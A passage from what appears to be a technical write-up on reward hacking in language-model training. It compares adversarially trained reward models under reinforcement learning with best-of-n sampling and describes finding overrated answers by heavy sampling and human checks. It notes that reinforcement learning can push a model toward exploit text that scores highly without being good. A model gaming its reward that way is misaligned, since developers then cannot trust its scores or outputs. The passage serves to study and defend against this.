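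*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar results from training Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using either an ordinary reward model or one that had undergone several kinds of adversarial training. With the adversarially trained reward models, the language models tended to move less per token from their starting point, and a language model acting as judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training reduced the movement further but did not change the judge's preferences by a statistically significant amount.

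Both results concern reinforcement learning and may not carry over fully to best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write text that the reference model would almost never produce, such as the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found by direct search. Removing such an exploit from the reward model does not help best-of-n, because the answers that harm it are ones the reference model writes perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand draws.

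Developers can find answers that the reward model overrates directly, by sampling heavily. A developer could draw 512 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, have people check the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and retrain the reward model on the results. This takes 512,000 generated answers but only 1,000 human checks. Stiennon and colleagues' training data for summaries included comparisons of this kind. The retrained reward model will overrate different answers, so the developer would have to repeat the process and then measure the true-reward curve again on new prompts.
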